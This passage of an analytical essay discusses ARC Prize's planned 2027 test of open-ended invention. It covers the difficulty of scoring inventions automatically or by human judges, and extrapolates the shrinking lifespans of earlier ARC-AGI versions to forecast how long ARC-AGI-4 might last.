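ARC Prize plans to launch its next test in the first quarter of 2027. The test targets what the organisers call the invention gap, which Faisal describes as tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. Case and Danger describe the target as open-ended innovation. By choosing it, the organisers are in effect predicting that systems able to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game will still be bad at inventing things.

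The forecast is plausible, and METR's results on designing evaluations support it a little. But the organisers will have to decide how to score inventions. If a program can score them, perhaps by measuring how much a new idea helps with later tasks, the score is an exact check, and by the March paper's reasoning developers can train on it. If people have to score them, the test will be slow and expensive, and the judges may disagree about what is new.

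The earlier versions give some idea of how long an automatically marked test might last. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about 61 months, ARC-AGI-2 about 20 and ARC-AGI-3 about eight, so each new version lasted about a third to two fifths as long as the one before. If that pattern continues, ARC-AGI-4 will last about three months. Three cases are far too few to trust, and the designers have changed the target each time, but anyone who forecasts that it will last for years needs a reason that didn't apply to the other three.
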